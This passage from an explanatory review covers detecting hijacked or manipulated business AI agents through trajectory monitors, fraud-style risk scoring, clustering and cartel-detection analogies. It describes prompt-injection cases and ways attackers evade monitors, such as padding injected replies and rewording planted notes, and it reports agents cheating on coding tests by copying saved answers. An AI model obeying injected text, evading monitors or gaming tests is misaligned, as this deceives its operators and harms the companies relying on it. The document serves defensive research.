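In an exercise at a technology company, also included in the study, an internal team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies the result by running it and writes a report. In one attack, a configuration file in a public repository made the agent write the report before verifying the result. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 crafted sequence anomalies, or 94.3%. The agent was a production system, but the attacks took place in an authorised sandbox and did not involve purchasing. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate,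 so the exercise does not show how much legitimate work the monitor would have interrupted.

### Scoring a run like a card payment

TraceAegis treats order and content as tests that a run passes or fails. Payment companies usually score fraud by degree, adding up weak signals from a series of transactions. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to agents. Its detector calculates a risk score after the agent proposes an action but before it takes place.

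The score uses 42 features of the run so far. Eleven describe the current text, such as its length and any attempt to override instructions. Eight summarise the session, including retries, refused actions and the variety of tools. Six describe the proposed tool and whether it suits the request. Another six cover untrusted content and sensitive resources. The remaining 11 are modelled on fraud signals.

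An invented example shows how the fraud-style features work. An assistant fetches a web page, opens a payroll file and then proposes to email an address outside the company. Suppose these actions carry risk values of 1, 3 and 4:

- The cumulative risk rises from 1 to 4 and then to 8, and the detector also records that it rose at every turn.
- Two of the last three actions used high-risk tools, which gives a burst score of 2/3.
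- The recipient never appears in the legitimate training runs, so the novelty flag is 1. Banks use a similar flag when a customer logs in from a new device.
- The gap between the sensitive read and the external message is one turn.

A model made up of 180 small decision trees turns all the features into a risk score r. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, determine what happens next:

- r < τ₁: allow the action.
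- τ₁ ≤ r < τ₂: restrict the agent, for example by disabling powerful tools or asking a person to confirm.
- r ≥ τ₂: block the action and log it.

The middle option is useful in business because a false alarm there may require only a confirmation. Unlike TraceAegis, this detector trains on labelled attacks, and it uses a profile of legitimate runs only for its novelty flags.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and set aside 1,200 legitimate and 1,200 adversarial ones for testing. The detector's AUC was 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Precision was 0.90, recall 0.66 and F1 0.76. A competing detector, which used a language model to read the last three turns, had an F1 of 0.71 and took 43 milliseconds per check, compared with 4.6 for the decision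 trees.

The detector had a recall of 0.66 but prevented 92% of attacks from reaching an unsafe action. These figures can differ because recall counts every partial run as a separate case, including the opening turns of an attack, when the agent may have done nothing suspicious. To prevent an attack, the detector only has to intervene once before the harm occurs.

Yu and colleagues also retrained the detector with different groups of features:

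| Features used | F1 | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 0.81 | 94% |
| Fraud-style only | 0.76 | 87% |
| Session only | 0.74 | 86% |
| All except fraud-style | 0.68 | 76% |
| All except session | 0.65 | 86% |
| All except untrusted content and sensitive resources | 0.82 | 97% |

The full detector scored somewhat higher here than in the main test, so these figures are best compared with one another. Attacks prevented fell most without the fraud-style features, but F1 fell further without the session features. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that losing the fraud-style features does the most damage therefore holds for attacks prevented but not for F1. Both groups of features track behaviour over several turns, and either one on its own came fairly close to the full detector.

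However, the test favours such features. The attacks came from four templates: reading a sensitive file and emailing it out, doing the same after harmless page fetches, moving step by step to riskier tools, and reading several sensitive files in a row before sending a message. Yu and colleagues designed the burst score to capture the last template and the read-to-send gap to capture the first. The results show that the features can recognise those patterns, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks that someone else might devise.

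The simulated agent had no tool for placing orders. A purchasing version would need equivalents, such as a flag for a supplier's new bank account or a running total of recent spending. Those could expose a fake vendor, but an established supplier that had manipulated the agent would be harder to detect because its name and account would already be familiar.

### Finding the step where an attack entered

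An investigator with a flagged run still has to work out which email, web page or record caused the problem. DriftNet tries to answer that directly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained it to give a verdict on the whole run and one of four labels to each step:

- benign, if the step serves the user's task
- injection point, if the step brought in an instruction that the agent later followed
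- hijacked, if the action serves the attacker
- failed injection, if the step brought in an instruction that the agent refused

In one training example, a customer asks a bank's agent about a loan. A fee lookup returns the fees along with a fake policy containing instructions to send sensitive information to an outside address. In its next action, the agent adds the owner of that address as a payment beneficiary. The lookup is the injection point, and adding the beneficiary is a hijacked step.

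DriftNet converts the text of each step, including the agent's stated reasoning, into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. It adds four numbers that indicate whether the action involves email addresses or links outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then processes all the steps together, so it can label a step using the steps before and after it.

On 1,722 test runs, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and had an F1 of 0.983. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had refused an injected instruction, but it wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate runs that contained suspicious-looking text. A simple classifier based on keywords, outside recipients and counts of risky tools caught 58% of the same attacks. When the agent obeyed the attacker for one or two steps and then returned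 to its task, the classifier caught only 11% of runs, while DriftNet caught 98.6%.

This is much more precise than the output of the other two systems. TraceAegis can identify a unit with an unfamiliar order or a failed condition, and the fraud-style detector can show the turn at which risk rose. With either system, the suspicious action may come several steps after the text that caused it.

DriftNet missed 12 attacks. In 11 of them, the hijacked actions were internal operations with no outside recipient, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, which may mean that the data was faulty. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 an attack probability below 0.12, so slightly lowering the threshold would not have caught them.

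Finding a fault is harder when there is no planted text to look for. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to detect an agent's own errors, such as wrong tool inputs, needless loops and work that continues after the task is finished. They created the errors by altering one step of a good run and having another model write the rest. TrajAD's F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%. It named the correct step and described the error adequately in 53.75% of cases, while models without this training did so in less than 10%. On a type of task missing from its training data, it detected errors about as well as a version trained on such tasks, but it located only 38.25% of them, compared with 52.5% for that version.

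TrajAD and DriftNet use different data and scoring rules, so their results are not directly comparable. TrajAD's results still suggest that DriftNet's precision depends partly on attacks leaving visible text at a specific step. A supplier's misleading claim about reliability may be just as visible, but nothing marks it as an instruction.

### Shortcuts in the test data

DriftNet's training and test runs come from a benchmark by the same researchers, described in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). A single language model wrote the benchmark's 12,536 runs, including the tool replies. The researchers looked for patterns that a detector could exploit without detecting the attacks themselves, and found several.

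The most serious pattern involves the fictional people and companies in the runs. Separate computing jobs generated the legitimate and attacked runs, and in four of the five subject areas most jobs invented their own characters. A lookup using only these identities, not the agent's behaviour, classified 86.1% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. Another pattern is that 28.9% of the injected texts name an address at the same fictitious domain, ext-audit.com.

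DriftNet's four contact features do not reveal identities, but its text input contains names and addresses. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain repeated the lookup on DriftNet's own split of the data, the lookup was right 86.9% of the time. Identity may explain part of DriftNet's verdict on whole runs, but it cannot easily explain how DriftNet found the exact step of an attack, since that requires comparing steps within one run.

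Shared task templates can inflate results in a similar way. If the same task appears in both training and test data, a detector can learn which tools go with that task instead of learning what an attack looks like. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this effect by comparing two ways of splitting data from a benchmark of 80 tasks. The AUC of a detector that used tool names and other metadata fell from 0.898 with a random split to 0.640 when training and test data had no tasks in common. For a detector that used only the content of the calls (their inputs and replies), AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

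Yu and colleagues split their interactions at random, so runs from the same templates probably appeared in both the training and test sets. Their detector might do well on new wording of a known attack and badly on an attack with a different structure. DriftNet's test avoided this problem by using tasks that were absent from training.

A stricter check is to test a detector on a benchmark it was not trained on. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a separate collection of recorded agent runs. One was their reconstruction of DriftNet, whose code was not public. This reconstruction had an AUC of 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing.

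The same design reached 0.956 when it trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task itself was learnable. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definition of success, and it is unclear from the experiment which difference caused the failure. Surface patterns probably contributed. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary legitimate training runs but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all successful attacks and in no legitimate run.

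Unfamiliar tool names led to false alarms even within AgentDrift. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that had learned sequences of tools, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training the detector with some names randomly hidden kept the rate at 7% or below. A company that regularly adds tools could use the same technique, but it would still have to check the alert threshold on its own runs.

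Attackers can also change the patterns a detector relies on. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to have shorter tool replies. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected reply, recall fell from 68% to zero for the sequence detector and from 80% to 53% for the reconstruction of DriftNet. They did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. Of the 11 detector evaluations they reviewed, only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

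Real business exceptions are largely missing from these tests. In the TraceAegis study, legitimate runs had valid requests and the expected tool replies, so the monitor was never tested on a supplier's broken catalogue or an emergency purchase that skipped a step. AgentDrift includes 1,500 legitimate runs with alarming content, but about three-quarters mention $5,000 and a similar share mention an audit address at the user's own company. Few involve an outside recipient, the case in which ordinary work with clients and suppliers most resembles a leak.

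Those alarming runs exposed a weakness in using a language model as a reviewer. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked the data with the same model that had generated it, and the model rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 runs as faulty, often because it classed them as attacks. People who read a sample of 200 of these runs found the objections were wrong.

The tests also contain far more attacks than a company is likely to see. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the cases in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use.

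### Checking whether an action serves the request

Other monitors depend less on the details of past attacks. AlignmentCheck, a tool released by Meta that needs no training on past runs, has a language model check each action against the user's request and the earlier steps, and flag any that seems to serve a different purpose. Abbasi and colleagues measured its AUC on AgentDojo at 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, far above the trained detectors they had carried over from AgentDrift. Meta had previously evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo, which may have raised these scores.

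False alarms remained a problem, and their rate varied between benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs in AgentDojo but 31.3% in AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the legitimate runs had alarming content.

The source of a value can also be useful evidence. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that compares actions with known legitimate runs and records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted retrieval or an untrusted one. If a payment agent that had always taken account numbers from the vendor register took one from a supplier's email, the record would show the change even though the agent used its usual payment tool.

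### A purchase that passes every check

The $5,800 toner order from the previous section contains no such change, even if a best-seller claim on the vendor's product page led the agent to pass over the $5,200 offer. The agent took its usual steps and gave reliability as its reason.

The order of calls would match one that TraceAegis had learned. Even if the company added the vendor to the learned conditions, the name would match, because the agent has bought from this vendor before. The fraud-style detector would find no new recipient, sensitive file or burst of risky actions. AlignmentCheck would correctly pass the order, because ordering toner serves a request for toner. *Agent-Sentry* would find the vendor number in the approved register, as expected.

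DriftNet reads the product page, including the sentence that swayed the agent. But that sentence is an ordinary sales claim and does not tell the agent to do anything. The resulting order goes to a known supplier and resembles the internal actions in most of DriftNet's misses. The run has no failed call or needless step for TrajAD to report.

Better training data would help with many attacks, but it can't help a detector distinguish a manipulated run from a legitimate one if both produce the same record. The detector calculates a score f(x) from the record x of a run, so both runs receive the same score, and any threshold that flags one also flags the other. The agent could have placed this order without the sales claim, for example because the cheaper vendor had delivered late in March. In practice the two records would differ in small ways, such as the wording of the page, but honest vendors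 also call their products best-sellers.

A company could block the order with a rule that the agent must always choose the cheapest certified vendor. That would prevent this manipulation, but it would also stop the agent from paying more for faster delivery or better toner. If the company wants to allow those choices, it has to accept some $5,800 orders. It can still measure how often the agent chooses the expensive vendor, but it needs records of many purchases to do so.

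## Grouping decisions to reveal a common influence

A manipulated toner order may leave the same record as an honest one, but over many orders a company can measure whether a supplier wins more often than its history predicts. The company can then look for something the extra wins have in common, such as a document the agent read before each one.

### Counting a supplier's wins

Suppose an invented supplier, Northline, normally wins 10% of comparable awards, meaning purchases of similar goods for which the same suppliers were eligible. In a 13-week quarter, a company's purchasing agent makes 600 such awards and gives 90 of them to Northline. If each award independently had a 10% chance of going to Northline, the expected number of wins would be 60. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the total, would be

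√(600 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 7.35

The z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

z = (90 − 60) / 7.35 ≈ 4.1

Chance alone would give Northline 90 or more wins in about one quarter in 13,000.

The same excess barely shows in a single week. Northline would normally win 4.6 of 46 awards, and at a 15% share it would win 6.9. That difference gives a z of only about 1.1, and few managers would investigate a supplier for winning seven orders instead of five.

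If Northline's true share has risen from p to q, the expected z after n awards is

z = (q − p)√n / √(p(1 − p))

For a rise from 10% to 15%, this simplifies to √n / 6. The expected z therefore reaches 3 after 324 awards, or about seven weeks. This is an average, so in roughly half of such cases z would still be below 3 at that point. Smaller effects take much longer to show. If the share rose only to 12%, the expected z would not reach 3 until 2,025 awards, or about 44 weeks.

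These figures assume that awards are independent, but one office move might produce 20 related orders that all go to the same supplier. If such batches doubled the variance, the standard deviation for the quarter would be 10.4 and z would fall to 2.9. The figures also assume that the 10% share is known. If the company had only one earlier quarter of data, with 60 wins in 600 awards, comparing the two quarters would give a z of about 2.6.

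A company would also test its other suppliers, and the more it tests, the more likely it is that one of them stands out by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 200 suppliers and an overall limit of 5%, a result must have a probability below 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025, to count. Northline's result counts, with a probability of about 0.000076. If the company also split every supplier's awards into 20 product categories, it would have 4,000 tests and a limit of 0.0000125, and a result like Northline's would no longer count. Repeating the tests every week would increase the number of tests further.

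### Turning records into clusters

Even a convincing excess does not explain why Northline won. The company can look for a cause by clustering its decisions, which means grouping similar ones. The software first turns each decision record into features it can compare. The next table shows these features for two invented awards.

| Feature | Award A | Award B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the cheapest eligible offer | 4% | 6% | 0.8 |
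| Reason given, without supplier names | Reliable delivery | Dependable delivery record | 0.9 |
| Documents retrieved | Purchasing policy, note 17, May price list | Purchasing policy, note 17, June price list | 0.5 |
| Date | 29 May | 1 June | 0.7 |
| Beneficiary | Northline | Northline | Held back |

For price and date, similarity falls steadily from 1 for equal values to 0 for a gap of ten percentage points or ten days. For the reason, a language model can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software measures how closely the lists agree. For documents, it can use Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both:

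J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two awards share two of four different documents, so J is 0.5. The average of the four similarities is about 0.73.

A plain average gives every feature equal weight, but features are rarely equally informative. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted sum to compare agents' sessions and chose the weights using a batch of sessions with known answers. The best weights were 0.6 for the pattern of tool calls, 0.4 for the wording of the prompt and 0 for timing. A company without known cases of manipulation would have to choose its weights by judgement.

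The software then groups similar records. A simple method links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7, and treats each connected set as a cluster. Density-based methods group records where many lie close together and leave isolated records ungrouped. Leaving records ungrouped suits purchasing data because most awards have no common influence.

Next, the company compares each cluster with what it would expect. It can check whether the cluster is larger than similar ones in earlier quarters, whether it began suddenly, and whether one supplier benefited unusually often. In a cluster of 50 awards, for example, the company would expect Northline to win about five.

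The last check is meaningful only if the software did not use the beneficiary to form the clusters. If it did, it would group Northline's wins together and then report that Northline had won most of that cluster. Other features can also reveal the supplier, for instance if the stated reason names it or if its prices are always 4% above the cheapest offer.

Shuffling the winning suppliers gives a fair comparison and corrects for the number of clusters. The company keeps the clusters as they are and randomly reassigns the winners among comparable awards, perhaps 1,000 times. After each shuffle, it records the most extreme concentration of wins in any cluster. It flags a real cluster only if that cluster's concentration is more extreme than the recorded value in 95% of the shuffles. Because each recorded value is the most extreme across all the clusters, the threshold rises when there are more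 of them.

Clustering decisions by similarity often fails because similarity mostly reflects the task. Two unrelated toner orders may look more alike than a toner order and a laptop order influenced by the same planted note. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool for reviewing agents' behaviour, addresses this by having a language model summarise the purpose of each action without naming files or projects. In one test, a reviewer using the summaries reached the first confirmed problem after an average of three actions, compared with 31 without them.

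Summaries can also remove the evidence. If they reduce both "note 17 recommends Northline" and "the policy recommends the cheapest supplier" to "followed company guidance", the software can no longer tell the decisions apart.

### Linking decisions through shared items

A graph avoids much of this problem by connecting each decision to specific items in its record, such as a document, supplier or bank account, instead of comparing decisions by overall resemblance. The toner order and the laptop order are linked through the planted note, however different they are otherwise. Refunds to different customers are linked if the money goes to the same account, and emails from different assistants are linked if they copy in the same outside address.

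In the Northline example, suppose grouping by document shows that 34 of the 90 wins cite the same policy note. Without those wins, Northline has 56 of the remaining 566 awards, or 9.9%, so the note seems to account for the whole excess.

That calculation can mislead because it removes Northline's wins but keeps any awards where the agent used the same note but chose another supplier. Removing only its wins would lower any supplier's share. The company has to count every award where the agent used the note. The table shows two possibilities that fit the figures above.

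| | Note used in 40 awards | Note used in 340 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Northline's share with the note | 34 of 40, or 85% | 34 of 340, or 10% |
| Northline's share without the note | 56 of 560, or 10% | 56 of 260, or 21.5% |

If the agent used the note in 40 awards, the excess is concentrated in those awards. If it used the note in 340, Northline did no better than usual when the agent used it, and the company should look for the cause elsewhere. The company can also check the dates. If the note caused the excess and entered the document store in week 5, Northline's share should have been close to 10% until then.

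Grouping by the right document can also reveal the problem much sooner. Forty awards in a quarter is about three a week, so the agent would use the note about six times in the first two weeks. If Northline normally wins 10% of awards, the chance that it wins at least five of those six is about 0.000055. Five wins in six would therefore be slightly stronger evidence than 90 wins in 600 awards. The company would still need to correct for multiple tests, because if it ran this test on 2,000 documents, the chance that at least one would show a result this extreme by luck could be as high as 11%.

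An 85% share does not prove manipulation either, since the note could be an honest one about goods that only Northline stocks.

Graphs are less useful when an item is very common. If the agent reads the purchasing policy before every award, the policy links all 600 awards. One remedy is to weight each item by its rarity, for example with ln(N / n), where N is the number of decisions and n is the number that contain the item. The policy then has a weight of ln(600 / 600) = 0, and a note used in 40 awards has a weight of ln(600 / 40) ≈ 2.7.

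Chains of shared features can also group unrelated decisions. One award may share a note with a second, which shares a delivery address with a third. A method that joins all connected awards would put all three in one cluster, although the first and third have nothing in common.

An attacker can break a link by using different items across decisions instead of a shared one. Five notes with different wording and file names would each appear in only a few awards, and several shell companies could share the profits. A graph also cannot link decisions through something the company never logged, such as a memory entry the system inserted automatically. Comparing the five notes by meaning may still connect them, so a company has reason to use both approaches.

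### Synchronised accounts at Facebook

The best-documented success with this kind of grouping comes from social media and involves human users' accounts rather than AI agents. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find fake and hijacked accounts working together.

SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the page the user liked or the IP address they used. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. If one account performs ten actions in a week and another performs eight, with six matches between them, their Jaccard similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. The system links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected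 set of accounts as a cluster.

The method relies on attackers' economic constraints. They have a limited number of machines, and their customers often pay for a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. Both constraints push the attackers' accounts to act on the same objects at about the same time, whereas ordinary users' actions are more spread out.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security team checked random samples and found that, for each of the five types of activity monitored, at least 99% of the flagged accounts were malicious. In the three types where Facebook had existing defences for comparison, those defences had missed more than 70% of the accounts.

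These results measure precision. Nobody knew how many malicious accounts existed, so Cao and colleagues could not say what share SynchroTrap had missed. They proved a limit on how many accounts could act on one object undetected by spreading out their actions, but for a week divided into hours, their formula gives about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is far too high to be useful.

The high precision also depended on scale. Facebook discarded clusters below 200 accounts because, in its experience, almost every account in larger clusters was malicious. A company that makes 600 comparable awards in a quarter cannot use a cut-off that high, since the suspicious group in the Northline example contains only 34 wins.

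Timing may also be less helpful for business agents. A planted note takes effect only when someone needs toner, so the affected orders could be weeks apart. Orders that far apart would fall outside a one-hour window, but the shared note and supplier would still connect them.

Very common objects were a practical problem for Facebook. Most internet addresses had fewer than 100 users in a day, but a few had more than 100,000, and comparing every pair of users on those could have taken days. The engineers solved this by dividing the work into short overlapping periods. A company that groups agent decisions by shared documents also has to decide whether sharing a very common document is evidence of a common influence.

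### Cartels and their bids

Economists use similar comparisons to find cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices or on who will win each contract. The firms' losing bids are often not meant to win. A manipulated agent is on the buyer's side of a purchase rather than the suppliers', but in both cases each decision may look normal on its own.

The working paper *Complementary Bidding and the Collusive Arrangement* (Clark, Coviello and De Leverano, 2025) covers 662 asphalt contracts in Montreal and Quebec City from 2007 to 2013. In Montreal, six firms allegedly shared out the work until a television report and a police investigation in October 2009. Quebec City, where nobody had alleged collusion among asphalt firms, served as a comparison.

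Each bid was compared with the lowest rival bid. If three firms bid $60, $75 and $78 a ton, the winner's difference is −$15 and the losers' differences are +$15 and +$18. In Montreal before the investigation, losing bids were often close to the winning bid but seldom tied with it, so the differences were concentrated just above and just below zero, with few at zero itself.

According to testimony to a public inquiry, the pattern arose because the chosen winner told the other firms roughly what to bid. Identical bids might have attracted attention, while a large gap would have meant the winner could have charged more. One former executive said that if his own bid was $2.31 million, he would tell a rival to bid $2.38 million, to leave a margin in case a secretary made a typing error.

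The pattern disappeared after the investigation began. The share of differences between $0.50 and $1.00 on either side of zero fell by 16 to 18 percentage points relative to Quebec City, or by about 12 after adjusting for other factors such as oil prices. The comparison excluded auctions that new firms had entered, so their arrival does not explain the change.

Investigators rarely have a clean city for comparison, so Clark and colleagues also designed a test that needs only the suspect market:

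1. Calculate the differences for all bids.
2. Remove the winning bids and recalculate, as if the second-lowest bidder in each auction had won.
3. Compare the two sets of differences near zero. Without a cartel, they should be similar.

In Montreal during the alleged cartel, the share of differences in the $0.50 to $1.00 range on each side of zero was about ten percentage points higher in the original set. The test found no such excess in Montreal afterwards or in Quebec City in either period, but the two Quebec City samples contained only 22 and 24 contracts, so it could easily have missed a modest effect there. *Complementary bidding and cartel detection* applied an earlier version of the method to two Nordic asphalt cartels and correctly rejected competitive bidding in both.

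This test would not expose the note that favours Northline, because the note changes how the agent chooses among bids, and the bids could all be honest. A company could still use the idea of building a comparison from its own data when it has no clean comparison.

### Firms that keep meeting

Cartel researchers also use graphs. Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, linked firms that bid for the same contracts, with stronger links between those that met more often. They then looked for groups with two properties:

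- Coherence is the geometric mean of the strengths of the links in a group divided by their ordinary mean. Three links of strength 8 give a coherence of 1, while links of strength 1, 8 and 15 give about 0.62. A high value means that all the members meet about equally often.
- Exclusivity is the share of the members' total link strength that lies within the group. A high value means that they seldom bid against outsiders.

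Such groups are well placed to collude because their members can learn to trust one another and few outsiders can undercut them.

Wachs and Kertész tested the method on school milk contracts in Ohio in the 1980s. Two dairies had confessed to rigging bids with a third near Cincinnati. The method identified the three as a group in every year from 1981 to 1990, with high coherence and exclusivity. To see what would happen by chance, they shuffled firms among contracts 100 times for each year, keeping each firm's number of bids and each contract's number of bidders the same.

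They then applied the method to nearly 150,000 public contracts in Georgia, the country, from 2011 to 2016. This time they shuffled firms only within product classes, so that a dairy could not be shown bidding for software work. They called a group suspicious if it scored above the 80th percentile of the shuffled groups on both measures. Suspicious groups won at an average of 93.8% of the buyer's maximum price, compared with 91.4% for other groups. In 13% of suspicious groups, a member had formally protested against another member's contract, compared with 24% of other groups.

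Those differences are consistent with collusion, but Georgia had no confirmed procurement cartels to check them against. Firms that specialise in the same product in the same region would also meet often and face few outsiders.

The number of possible groups seriously complicates any such search. For example, 95 firms can form nearly 58 million groups of five. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, reduced the number by starting from known connections, such as shared owners or managers, subcontracts and joint bids. They then tested whether a group's members entered the same auctions more often than similar firms did, and whether their bids together shifted the result.

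They checked the tests on 276 roadworks auctions in Turin, where a court had found that eight cartels, made up of 95 firms, had rigged the bidding. The tests found systematic coordination in seven of the eight cartels, and the members of the eighth had rarely coordinated their bids. A company could narrow its search in the same way by starting with suppliers that share a director, address or bank account.

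Coordination doesn't always harm the buyer, though. In these auctions, the bidder closest to a kind of average won, so firms had little reason to offer a low price. Conley and Decarolis argue that groups trying to shift the average probably saved the city money, at the expense of honest bidders.

### Evidence from AI agents

There is little direct evidence that clustering can expose manipulation of a business agent. Three studies from 2026 grouped or compared large numbers of agent runs, but none used a company's purchases, refunds or payments, and none grouped decisions by who benefited.

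Park and colleagues come closest, because their attacker is an outsider who targets several agents. In their main scenario, the attacker hides an instruction in a code review that a programming agent reads. Reworded versions then reach a customer-support agent and a data-analysis agent run by other teams. Each agent's guard might flag one odd session, but only a gateway that all three agents share could connect the sessions.

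The researchers generated about 2,000 sessions, of which 70% were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to campaigns of several sessions. Their method compared sessions by their sequences of tool calls, including failures, and by small habits of wording in the prompts. It had an AUC of 0.82 for ranking pairs of sessions from the same campaign above unrelated pairs. Linking sessions by the risk scores of ordinary single-session detectors gave 0.52 at best, and asking language models to group the sessions gave 0.51, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

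Ranking pairs was easier than forming clean clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well clusters match the real campaigns, the method scored 0.44 on campaign sessions alone and 0.27 when the data included all the harmless traffic. Legitimate teams also formed clusters because they have their own working habits.

Part of the 0.82 AUC came from writing style. Park and colleagues tested this by giving each simulated attacker two styles and sharing each style among several attackers. They then compared sessions by the same attacker in different styles with sessions by different attackers in the same style. The AUC fell to 0.60. With tool calls alone it was 0.69. With wording alone it was 0.27, meaning that sessions by different attackers in the same style usually scored as more similar than sessions by the same attacker in different styles. In recordings from two real agent frameworks,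 the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71. They recommend using the scores to decide which sessions an analyst should read together, not to block anything automatically.

The study's method does not use the beneficiary or compare lists of retrieved documents, the two features that matter most in the Northline example. Adding them might improve the results for purchasing, but the study did not test this.

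*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies a different threat, in which users split a harmful computing task among many accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. *Magnet* (2026) similarly finds that checks on single sessions fail when a user builds up a harmful capability over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) provides a benchmark for threats that span sessions.

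Brown and colleagues' monitor could still be useful for business agents because it groups activity as it happens. It compares each new request with a summary point for each existing cluster, since comparing it with every earlier request would be too slow. It then adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. When a cluster accumulates enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

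Pooling evidence helped, but its advantage depended on the amount of harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor that pooled evidence caught 81 to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and 1.5% of harmless conversations refused, monitors caught 66% of attacks with pooling and 55% without it. Manipulated purchases would probably be rarer than one for every 100 harmless ones.

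Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found that renaming files or rewording task descriptions could scatter one attack across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The researchers responded by letting the monitor search a set of related clusters for each request. An attacker who plants five differently worded notes would exploit the same weakness.

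*Hodoscope*, the tool that summarises agents' actions, looks for cheating by agents, not outside manipulation. It compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same test, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group. Zhong and colleagues used it to discover that agents taking a programming test could copy the answers from the project's saved history. After the test's maintainers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

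The next table gives the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of cheating in each of three tests.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hodoscope* | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Standard clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Standard clustering did worse than reading actions at random in one test, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its best setting. It ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters, so harmless one-off oddities could rank above a repeated pattern of cheating. *Hodoscope* also factors in how common an action is within its own group.

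A company could use the same approach to compare purchasing runs that used a particular note with runs that did not. The choice of groups matters, because a behaviour that is equally common in all of them will not stand out. If every agent in a company reads from the same poisoned memory store, comparing agents with one another would reveal little, and comparing runs from before and after the note entered the store would be more likely to reveal the note's influence.

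## Deciding whether an alert is manipulation or legitimate business

Suppose a company finds that Northline wins 85% of awards when the company's agent uses a certain note, and 10% otherwise. The company still has to decide whether the note is honest. That judgment depends on how common manipulation is and how much better manipulation explains the evidence than ordinary business does.

### How rare manipulation lowers precision

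Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are manipulated, depends on the base rate π, which is the share of all cases that are manipulated:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

TraceAegis's best purchasing result, with GPT-OSS-120B, was a recall of 93.3% and a false-positive rate of about 6%. Liu and colleagues reported a precision of 94%, but half of their test runs were abnormal. The next table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 10,000 runs at a company where manipulation is rare.

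| | 1% of runs manipulated | 0.1% of runs manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated runs | 100 | 10 |
| Manipulated runs flagged | 93 | 9 |
| Legitimate runs flagged | 594 | 599 |
| Precision | 14% | 1.5% |

At the lower base rate, staff would investigate about 600 runs to find nine manipulated ones. This estimate holds only if TraceAegis would catch a biased choice between approved suppliers as reliably as it caught misrouted requests, which is optimistic.

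The version of TraceAegis with the highest F1 is not the most precise when manipulation is rare. The Gemini 2.0 Flash version missed more abnormal runs but raised only three false alarms, and its precision would be 47% if 1% of runs were manipulated. That estimate is very uncertain. Three false alarms in 300 runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the precision could be anywhere from 23% to 81%.

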